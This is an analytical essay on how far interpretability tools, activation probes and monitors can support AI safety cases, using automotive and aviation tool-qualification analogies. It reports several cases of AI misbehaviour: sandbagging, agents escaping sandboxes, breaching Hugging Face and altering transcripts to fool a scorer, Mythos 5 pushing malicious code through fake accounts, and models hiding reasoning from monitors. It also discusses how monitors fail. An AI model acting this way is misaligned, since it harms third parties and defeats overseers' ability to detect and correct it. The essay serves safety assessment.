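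A ranking score such as AUC can make a probe look better than it is. In *AgentDecept* (October 2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when set to 1%. Even at the 2% setting, an honest run of 20 turns would trigger a review about a third of the time if turns were independent and one alarm were enough to flag a run.

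The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts of a Gemini model's actions. The result therefore shows that one model's activations can reveal falsification in another model's transcript, but not that a probe can detect an intention to deceive in the model that has it. Taylor and colleagues applied their probes to the suspect model itself. On one sandbagging model, the probes indicated deception across many tasks where prompting and reading transcripts had failed, but habits such as double negatives also triggered them.

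Sparse autoencoders, the main tool in Grosse's sketch, have had disappointing results since then. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers published a post on their negative results with the method. In the conversation *White-box Methods for AI Control*, an interviewer asked Neel Nanda, one of those researchers, whether they had given up on it, and he answered "Basically". Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders in December 2025, after their game had ended and they knew the answers, and found no strong evidence that the tools would have changed the outcome. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model in *AuditBench* two months later, and they did not help Karvonen and colleagues' predictors in August 2026.

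Sparse autoencoders have had individual successes. Some *AuditBench* models were biased against AI regulation. In the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 runs by chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. But it found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Grosse's argument allows a better tool to replace the sparse autoencoder, but it would still need examples of the aim that the developer hopes is absent.

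### Amodei's case for interpretability and Nanda's reply

Amodei's April 2025 essay makes the strongest case for examining a model's internals. Developers can question a model and watch what it does, but that evidence is unreliable if the model is deceptive. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer has some value but nobody should depend on it. If researchers could read a model's internal reasoning, they might catch it planning to deceive, and the debate over whether such plans exist would no longer be purely theoretical.

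Amodei also had grounds for optimism, because within a few years researchers had gone from studying single neurons to features, and then to circuits, which show how features combine. For example, when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can follow a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Amodei wanted a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. But he conceded that much work remained. Anthropic had found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

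Nanda, who had once shared this hope, replied that people who held it judged behavioural and interpretability evidence by different standards. He agreed that behaviour is an unreliable guide to a deceptive model, but thought interpretability had equally deep problems. The tools make errors and leave parts of the model unexplained, and researchers have no ground truth to measure their progress against. A model also seems to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside its tidy mechanisms, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them. Someone who understood 99% of a model would still not know whether the remaining 1% contained deception.

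Nanda therefore expects neither approach to become highly reliable for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough, where highly reliable means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He still wants interpretability among the safeguards, because a method whose errors differ from those of the others can catch some of the problems they miss. He allows that very large numbers of AI researchers might change this outlook in ways he cannot predict.

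Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Both expect developers to combine interpretability with other methods, and Nanda corrected his post after rereading Amodei, who had not said that interpretability was the only reliable path. Developers could also meet Amodei's goal of detecting *most* problems and still miss one well-hidden aim, and Nanda's argument requires only that such a miss is possible. They disagree about how much evidence a clean scan will provide. Amodei expects future scans to work like medical ones, so that a clear result is reassuring. Nanda thinks that interpretability might demonstrate misalignment, but that failing to find any is only weak evidence that there is none.

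Research teams have since moved in Nanda's direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to explain networks fully to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, including tracing the causes of misbehaviour that has already happened.

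But Lindsey's reasons for the change partly support Amodei. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so watching what they say and do may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. The need for internal evidence is growing, as Amodei predicted. A complete scan is still distant, but at least three years remain of the five to ten he bet it would take.

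### Finding a fault and showing that there is none

Showing that a model has a fault takes different evidence from showing that it has none. A developer can show that a fault exists with one verified finding, even if the tool that led to it usually fails. Verification matters because *AuditBench* models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they did not have, but it can be done without the tool. For example, anyone who suspects that parameter names mislead a model can rename the parameters and count the model's mistakes. In a safety case, a verified harmful aim would be a defeater for the claim that the model has none, however few of the model's features anyone understood.

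To argue from a clean search that a model has no harmful aims, a developer needs to know how often the search would have found one. AISI argues that trust in negative evidence requires a positive argument that the search was reliable, for example that a red team had the skill and the incentive to succeed. Tests on deliberately planted flaws do not supply a detection rate for aims that arise naturally. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending only on how the researchers had trained the target model. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training comes closest to the difficulty of auditing a future frontier model.

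Developers make negative claims all the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, claims that unknown, severe misalignment of a pervasive kind is "very unlikely" in its models. It gives four supporting claims:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
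- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Only the alignment assessment examines the finished models. Anthropic can combine "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" into "very unlikely" only if these lines of evidence are at least partly independent, and they may not be. If its audits had overlooked some kind of aim in earlier models, the good experience with those models would be misleading for the same reason as the new assessment. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low, which is easier to defend because limits on what the model can do also support it.

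The same division applies to the work on pedestrian detectors. The discovery that a detector relied on surfboards was a positive finding, and this use of interpretability transfers well to language models. A developer can look inside a model for a specific suspected fault, then confirm it by changing the input. The carmaker's methods for checking a vector also transfer. An assessor can test whether a second fit gives the same direction, and whether a probe for deception responds to something that merely accompanied deception in the examples.

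The claim that a detector uses *nothing* improper was already the weakest one in safety cases for perception systems, and it is weaker still for language models. Carmakers have plenty of pictures of legs, and can add pictures of surfboards once somebody thinks of them. A developer looking for a frontier model's intent to carry out a harmful plan has only invented examples, role-play and models that somebody deliberately made misaligned. An assessor could accept the narrower claim that a search found no aim of a stated kind in stated contexts. The tools and investigators would need to have already found a given share of similar planted aims, without wrongly flagging too many models that had none.

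## Reading internal activity during deployment and after incidents

A search before release can't cover every situation in which a model will be used, so developers also monitor models after deployment. A monitor computes a score from the model's activations as the model runs. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding system responds, for example by refusing a request, pausing an agent or alerting an engineer. Automotive researchers have built the same kind of monitor for neural networks that process camera images.

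### The safety cage in a braking system

SMIRK, an open-source research prototype, brakes the car when its neural network detects a pedestrian ahead. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes SMIRK's "safety cage", a monitor that estimates how much each camera image differs from the network's training data. If the difference is large, SMIRK discards the network's output and signals the driver to take over. A car without a driver would need to reach a safe state by itself, such as by stopping at the roadside.

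Monitors of this kind can use the image or the activations to score how unfamiliar an input is. The score doesn't measure error, since a network may correctly detect a pedestrian in a strange costume and miss one on an ordinary pavement. A correct alarm also helps only if the rest of the system responds in time. If the driver needs two seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres first, so an alarm raised 20 metres from a pedestrian comes too late.

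When the network misses a pedestrian, the chance that the fallback prevents a collision is therefore

$$P(\text{alarm}) \cdot P(\text{response in time} \mid \text{alarm}) \cdot P(\text{response works} \mid \text{in time})$$

With invented values of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is about 0.68. A carmaker that quoted only the monitor's 95% would greatly overstate the protection.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed the AMLAS guidance to produce a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a braking system. Detection of unfamiliar inputs is one element among 34 items of evidence. They also tested the braking system as a whole, because many safety violations do not show up when engineers test the network alone. They worked entirely in a simulator, with a deliberately minimal operational design domain. They warn that simulated data are especially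 limited as a source of negative examples, so a false-alarm rate measured on simulated roads may not hold on real ones.

Developers of frontier models have to support a similar chain. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose six claims about monitoring agents inside an AI company, including that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the monitors can be trusted. The six claims deliberately leave out sandboxes and blocking. Supporting all six would show that someone would notice and disclose an incident, but not that anyone would stop it.

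An incident in July 2026 shows why coverage needs its own claim. Agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's current monitor of written reasoning was not running at the time. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, as Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable*.

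### Probes that screen requests to Gemini and Claude

The best-documented activation monitors for language models detect misuse by users. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Experts can write as many of these requests as they need to train a probe. But the features of high concern in Grosse's sketch hardly ever occur in a safe model, so success at detecting misuse is only weak evidence that a probe could detect a model's own harmful intent.

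The probe scores each token from its activations in one middle layer, then combines the scores into a single number for the whole prompt. The older method takes the mean. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Leaving out the weights that it learns for individual tokens, the two are

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad s_{\text{window}} = \max_{t}\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} s_j$$

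where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that each score 10, in a prompt of 900,000 tokens that otherwise score 0. The mean is about 0.0006, while the highest window scores 10.

Kramár and colleagues compared both probes with a monitor that asks Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a prompt is an attack. The figures are percentages.

| Type of prompt | Mean probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
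|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless questions about security | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Harmless prompts of about 900,000 tokens | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
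| Attacks reworded by another model | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

Neither probe was trained on long prompts. The mean probe missed nearly every attack in them, while the selected probe missed 3%. Taking a maximum also raises the risk of false positives, because a long harmless prompt has many more chances to produce a stray high score. One variant, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

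The selected probe's miss rate ranges from 3% to 42% depending on the type of attack, so quoting one overall rate in a safety case would be misleading. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. An assessor would want error rates for each type of input the developer expects, and some allowance for types that nobody has tried.

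False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then among a million short requests the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 78 would be real. Refusing every flagged request would turn away thousands of ordinary users. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, which acts on the probe's score when that score is clearly high or low and passes uncertain cases to a language model.

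Running the probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language-model monitors, because Gemini has already computed the activations. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Google DeepMind has since put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini.

Anthropic uses a similar cascade to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the cascade, in which a linear probe screens every exchange while Claude is still writing and sends suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier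 system. The cascade also needed less than a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

The flag rate limits how many harmless exchanges the system can stop, but it doesn't measure how many harmful ones get through. For that, Cunningham and colleagues rely on more than 1,700 hours of attempts by hired attackers, none of whom found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. The hired attackers had also failed to find such a method against an earlier cascade without probes, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to break a system is useful evidence about attackers of similar skill and resources.

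Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and language-model classifiers appear to pick up different signals, which matters more to a safety case than either error rate alone. In the Gemini tests, the selected probe and Flash each missed 8.58% of short attacks. If their misses were independent, about 0.7% of these attacks would get past both, but if both missed the same attacks, 8.58% would. A developer who claims two layers of defence therefore has to measure how often both miss the same attack.

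### Translating activations into text

Unlike probes, natural language autoencoders don't require anyone to choose a question in advance, so a monitor built on them might report a problem that nobody had listed. In a December 2026 account of the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey reports that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

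Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that nothing in the autoencoders' training directly rewards true text, which is one reason for caution. When they used the autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they confirmed their findings with other interpretability methods and by changing the prompt. A live monitor rarely has time for such checks before an agent's next action. An autoencoder used as a secondary monitor can still send suspicious cases to a person or a slower system, and developers can credit it in a safety case with the extra incidents it catches in trials.

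### What models leave out of their written reasoning

Most monitoring of agents still relies on what they write and do. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning is especially convenient to monitor because another language model can read it, so nobody has to train a probe.

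In May 2026, UK AISI predicted in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that this source of evidence would weaken. The paper, which draws partly on 25 expert interviews, identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, including a change to designs that reason entirely in internal states and write nothing down. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that support monitoring were already weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

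*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the main figures from AISI's tests. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

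These results show that models can complete some tasks without writing out their reasoning, but not that a model would plan sabotage that way. A long attack may need more written reasoning than a mathematics problem. Still, the longer the task a model can complete silently, the less an assessor can infer from written reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

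AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. Because Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

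The argument for reading activations is that they exist even when the model writes nothing. But *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) objects that a probe for a property named in human language may misrepresent the underlying computation, just as written reasoning may. The paper recommends sandboxes whose guarantees do not depend on language. For example, a sandbox can label all data that comes from the model and keep it out of specified files, whatever the model writes about its purpose.

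Mickens is right that neither kind of monitor can give a guarantee, but a safety case only has to show that the risk is tolerable, and an imperfect monitor can help reduce the risk to that level. Sandboxes cannot stop every harm either, because an agent may misuse files it needs for its work. The engineer who supervises the billing agent would want both the folder restrictions Mickens favours and a monitor for what the agent does inside the folder.

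### Whether reviewers can use the text as pilots and clinicians do

EASA separates explanations for engineers from explanations for pilots. Text about an agent's reasoning seems closer to an explanation for pilots, because it is in plain language and someone can read it while they still have a decision to make. Pilots can check an explanation against their instruments, and clinicians against the patient. A reviewer can compare an agent's text with its actions, but the text may run to tens of thousands of words, and some of it may be about facts the reviewer cannot check.

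A model's stated reasons can also mislead reviewers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that invalid justifications, like those Claude Mythos 5 gave for treating its targets as simulated, could make monitoring harder. A reviewer who read "these people are part of the test" might approve an attack on real people. Text generated from a model's activations can also include invented details.

If such text mentions a plan to hide an action, a reviewer can reasonably pause the agent, because a pause does little harm even if the text is wrong. Harmless text is a much weaker reason to let a risky action proceed, and pilots and clinicians most need explanations when deciding whether to let one proceed. To claim more, a developer would have to run trials like those needed for pilots' explanations and show that reviewers stop more bad actions with the text than without it.

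### Investigating an incident

After an incident, investigators already know what the model did, but they want to know why and where else it might do the same. They have days to work, and they can test a hypothesis by rerunning the episode with one thing changed.

In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but METR could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out more skilful ones that it had missed. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91 pages or in OpenAI's own report. He concedes that current interpretability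 tools work poorly on long episodes involving agents, so an attempt to use them might have failed.

A language model's activations depend on its weights and on the text it processes. Investigators can therefore recompute the activations afterwards, apart from small rounding differences, but only if they have the exact model and an accurate record of that text. A developer who promises to investigate incidents with interpretability tools should also promise to keep each version of the model and to store its transcripts where no agent can edit them.

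In the July incident during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports no real-world harm.

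Clearer information about its surroundings might prevent a repeat if Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the maintainer was simulated, but would not if the belief was an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This behavioural evidence counts against sincere belief. Internal evidence could add to it by showing whether the model represented its targets as real when it acted. Lindsey, who lists this incident among those his team has worked on, says that investigations often depend on such questions.

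Tools for reading internal activity have a modest record at finding the causes of model behaviour. Natural language autoencoders helped to diagnose some safety-relevant behaviours in the Opus 4.6 audit, but in tests by Karvonen and colleagues, their output almost never included the cause of a behaviour. Investigators should treat this output as a source of hypotheses and test them by rerunning the episode.

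XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in reconstructions of the incident, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or recognition of the test explains this. Researchers might help settle the question by steering the newer models to suppress that recognition and running the reconstruction again. If the attacks returned under this steering but not under steering with unrelated directions, the developer should not cite the earlier improvement as evidence of safer training.

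An incident is a defeater for at least one claim in a safety case, and its cause determines how many other claims it undermines. If an oddity in one prompt led Mythos 5 to attack, the incident may undermine only the claims that rely on that evaluation. If the model readily assumes that people are simulated, the incident also undermines claims about every agent with internet access. Until investigators have confirmed a cause, the assessor should assume that the wider set of claims is affected. AISI tightened its sandboxing and monitoring without waiting for an explanation, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

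The developer also has to revise its claims about the monitor. It can run the incident's transcripts through the monitor to see whether it would have raised an alarm, and how early. If the developer then retrains the monitor to catch that incident, it needs fresh cases to estimate the new detection rate.

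## How much weight interpretability evidence can bear

An interpretability method that finds no problems may have missed some. Engineers face the same risk with any program that checks other programs, and the car and aviation industries have rules for deciding how far to trust such tools. The rules cover ordinary software, but their reasoning applies equally well to a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

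### Confidence in tools under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 requires carmakers to evaluate the software tools they use to develop safety-related products. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, describe how their firm carries out this evaluation. For each use of a tool, the engineer answers two questions:

- Could a failure of the tool put a safety-related fault into the product?
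- Could a failure of the tool leave such a fault undetected?

If either answer is yes, the engineer lists the ways the tool could fail and looks for other steps in the development process that would prevent or catch each failure. The result is a tool confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3. At TCL1 the other steps are good enough and the tool needs no further work. At TCL3 they are weak, so the carmaker must show that the tool itself is trustworthy. Siemens, which sells engineering software, describes TCL1 as high confidence, meaning the confidence the carmaker already has. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* describes it as low because it refers to how much confidence in the tool must still be established.

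The tool confidence level depends on how the tool is used as well as on the tool itself. Suppose a carmaker uses a concept vector for "surfboard" to choose extra test pictures, in addition to a full test programme. A bad vector would waste some effort, but the ordinary tests would still run. If the carmaker instead cites the vector as its only evidence that the detector does not rely on surfboards, the vector belongs at TCL3, because nothing else would catch a mistake.

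2013 slides from the German testing company TÜV SÜD list four ways to qualify a TCL3 tool: confidence from earlier use, evaluation of its development process, validation of the tool itself, and development under a safety standard. ISO 26262 recommends the last two most strongly for the two most demanding automotive safety integrity levels. Interpretability methods are new and change quickly, so validation is the most realistic choice. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) gives an example from conventional software. The engineers treated an existing verification tool as a black box and ran it on a test set to see whether it detected violations.

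Even mature tools have faults. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) mentions one research program that reported eight new bugs in Simulink, which engineers use to design control systems, and another that reported nine. Clause 15 of ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and tools.

### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation has a separate standard for tools, DO-330, with five qualification levels ranging from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) explains how the level depends on what a tool error could do. The last column of the table extends the scheme to AI by analogy.

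| What the tool does | Level for the most critical software | Possible counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | A probe whose score the developer uses as a training target |
| It could miss an error, and the company uses its result to justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | A clean internal search that the developer cites as a reason to run fewer behavioural tests |
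| It could miss an error, but it replaces only the check that it automates | TQL-5 | A search that the developer adds to a full set of tests |

A tool needs no qualification if someone fully verifies its output by other means. An engineer can do this for a positive interpretability finding, for example by painting a surfboard out of an image to test whether a detector relies on it. When a search finds no problem, the engineer has nothing comparable to check, so the assessor has to rely on the tool.

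Pothon also considers whether two unqualified tools could replace a qualified one. He says that in principle they earn no credit, because "n x 0 = 0 for any n". He accepts, though, that using several may help to find errors, and that authorities have sometimes allowed the substitution for simple tasks such as comparing files. His principle is stricter than probability theory requires, since several weak tools together do provide some information, but an assessor who doesn't know any of their detection rates can't tell how much.

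### What an equivalent would demand of an interpretability method

Nobody qualifies interpretability methods in this way yet. An equivalent scheme would start by measuring a tool's error rates on models that its builders had not seen. If a tool finds the flaw in all of 14 flawed models, that supports a detection rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence, because a tool with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 14. To support a rate of 99%, the tool would have to find the flaw in all of 299 models. The developer also needs to test the tool on benign models, and 29 of them without a false alarm would support a false-alarm rate below 10%.

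These calculations assume that each flaw is drawn independently from the kind of flaw the safety case is about. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 planted behaviours, so it provides fewer than 56 independent draws. Its results would count for even less if planted flaws don't resemble natural ones.

The scheme would also require a stated range of validity. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that a tool's qualification applies only to a specific application and is fully the user's responsibility, although the supplier can provide test reports and other documents. A developer who borrows a deception probe would likewise have to establish the probe's error rates on the developer's own model. The range should cover the kind of aim, the languages and the length of the transcripts, since length alone was enough to make the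 older Gemini misuse probe fail.

Retraining the model would call for requalifying the interpretability tool. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company with an older qualification for a verification tool should analyse the impact of any change to the tool or its operating environment, then verify or qualify the tool again. An interpretability tool operates on a model's activations, so new weights change its operating environment.

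A trial safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) has a similar rule for the controls around a coding agent. After an update to the model, the software around it or its permissions, the agent may propose changes but not make them until the company has validated the new version. Full requalification would be expensive for developers who update their models every few weeks. After a small update, an impact analysis might justify a shorter check, such as running the old probe on a fixed set of flawed and benign models.

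Finally, the developer must not train the model against the measure. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Their experiment covered only written reasoning, but training on a probe's score creates the same incentive for the model to hide cheating from the probe. It also moves the probe to the top row of the aviation table, because an error in the probe can now affect the product. A developer who wants to use a probe in training therefore needs to audit the model with a different method that is kept out of training.

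### Saliency maps that hardly depended on the network

A tool can fail a more basic check than any of these, which is whether its output depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues ran this check on saliency maps in 2018. They took a trained image network and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely. They also trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

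When the researchers randomised the network's higher layers, maps from the plain gradient changed, as they should, but maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly did. The guided backpropagation maps looked convincing because they outlined the objects in the picture, but a simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, produces similar outlines. An engineer who used such a map to check a stop-sign detector would have seen an octagon whether or not the detector had learned to recognise that shape.

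The episode is a warning about judging explanations by whether people find them sensible. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring interpretability as

$$I = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \Leftrightarrow \text{expl}(f_N, x)] \cdot O_p(x)$$

where the bracket is 1 if the explanation of the network's decision on input $x$ agrees with a human's explanation, and $O_p(x)$ is again the probability of that input in use. Such a number would fit neatly into a statistical safety case. But a method that outlined every stop sign could score well on it while revealing nothing about the network, so the measure needs a separate test of faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the network computes.

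Later tests of faithfulness do more than randomise weights. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues deleted the pixels that an attribution method ranked as most important, retrained the network on the altered images and measured how much accuracy it lost. Without retraining, a network might lose accuracy simply because it had never seen images with missing pixels. Several widely used methods did no better than ranking the pixels at random.

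Heap and colleagues reported a similarly surprising result for language models in 2025. They trained sparse autoencoders on models with random weights, and the features got about the same automated interpretability scores as features from trained models. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Steering experiments guard against the same mistake when they include random directions as a control.

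The most relevant test for a safety case is whether a tool helps someone predict how a model's behaviour will change when the input changes. Karvonen and colleagues ran this test on natural behaviours, and none of the tools they tested helped. A developer could still cite a tool that failed this test as a source of hypotheses, but would have little basis for citing the fact that it found no problems.

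### Assurance claim points and defeaters

A safety case needs a place to record these doubts, and the assurance claim points in ISO's draft provide one. Each is a mark on the diagram, usually a small black square, that refers the reader to a separate argument for confidence in that part of the case, which keeps the main argument readable. For the claim that a model has no harmful aim of a stated kind, a developer could place them as follows:

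- On the assumption that planted flaws resemble natural ones, with evidence about how the researchers trained the flawed models.
- On the inference from "the audit found nothing" to "there is nothing of this kind to find", with the audit's error rates.
- On the audit report itself, with evidence that the investigators were independent and that nobody had trained the model against their tools.

Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and reviewing safety cases, requires the writer to search for defeaters as well as supporting evidence. It aims for indefeasible confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Any smaller doubts become residual risks, which someone has to assess and accept.

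Barrett and colleagues use the method in their trial and list 18 defeaters, each with a status and a severity. They treat an open defeater as a sign that evidence is missing, not that the case will fail. The doubt about natural aims would stay open in any current safety case that relied on a clean search. It could also change the conclusion, so a developer could not honestly call it a small residual risk without estimating its size.

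To weigh a piece of evidence, Assurance 2.0 asks whether it is more to be expected if the claim is true than if it is false. One way to put a number on this is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the evidence carries no weight. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies the question but reports verbal grades instead of numbers, because the probabilities were subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. The reviewers rated the stealth tests as moderate support for a claim about the tested tasks, but only weak support for a claim about deployment. An audit that finds nothing could reasonably be given the same two grades. Numbers are still useful for showing how much the answer depends on each assumption.

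### What a clean audit is worth

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim. An interpretability audit detects 80% of such aims and raises a false alarm on 10% of benign models. If $\pi$ is the initial probability, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that a model has the aim despite a clean result is

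$$P(\text{aim} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Of 1,000 such models, 50 would have a harmful aim. The audit would miss 10 of those 50 and pass 855 of the 950 benign models. So 10 of the 865 models that pass, or about 1.2%, would have a harmful aim. The table also includes behavioural tests that miss 30% of harmful aims and never raise a false alarm.

| Checks that came back clean | Clean models with the aim | Clean models without it | Chance of the aim |
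|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Audit that detects 80% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Audit that detects 30% | 35 | 855 | 3.9% |
| Behavioural tests only | 15 | 950 | 1.6% |
| 80% audit and tests, with independent misses | 3 | 855 | 0.35% |
| 80% audit and tests, where every aim the audit misses also passes the tests | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

The detection rate matters most when the developer has measured it on flaws unlike the ones the audit needs to find. Suppose the audit catches 80% of planted aims but only 30% of natural ones. After a clean audit, a developer who relies on the 80% rate will report a 1.2% chance that the model has the aim, when the right figure is 3.9%. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, a clean result is 4.5 times as likely from a model without the aim as from a model with it if the detection rate is 80%, but only about 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 30%.

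The conclusion also depends on the starting probability, which people disagree about far more than they do about the audit. Someone who started at 20% would still be at 5.3% after a clean result from the better audit. The audit flags 40 models with the aim and 95 without it, so a flagged model has only about a 30% chance of having the aim. That is enough to justify investigating the model, but not announcing that it is malicious.

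### When two methods miss the same aims

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the audit and the behavioural tests fail on the same models. If they fail independently, adding the audit to the tests cuts the remaining chance from 1.6% to 0.35%. If every aim the audit misses also passes the tests, the chance falls only to 1.2%.

A clean audit can even count very slightly against a model. Suppose the audit detects the aim in only 30% of the models that have it, and misses it in every model that passes the tests. Then 15 of 870 clean models have the aim, or 1.7%, slightly more than after the tests alone. The share rises because the audit flags some benign models but none of the dangerous ones that passed the tests.

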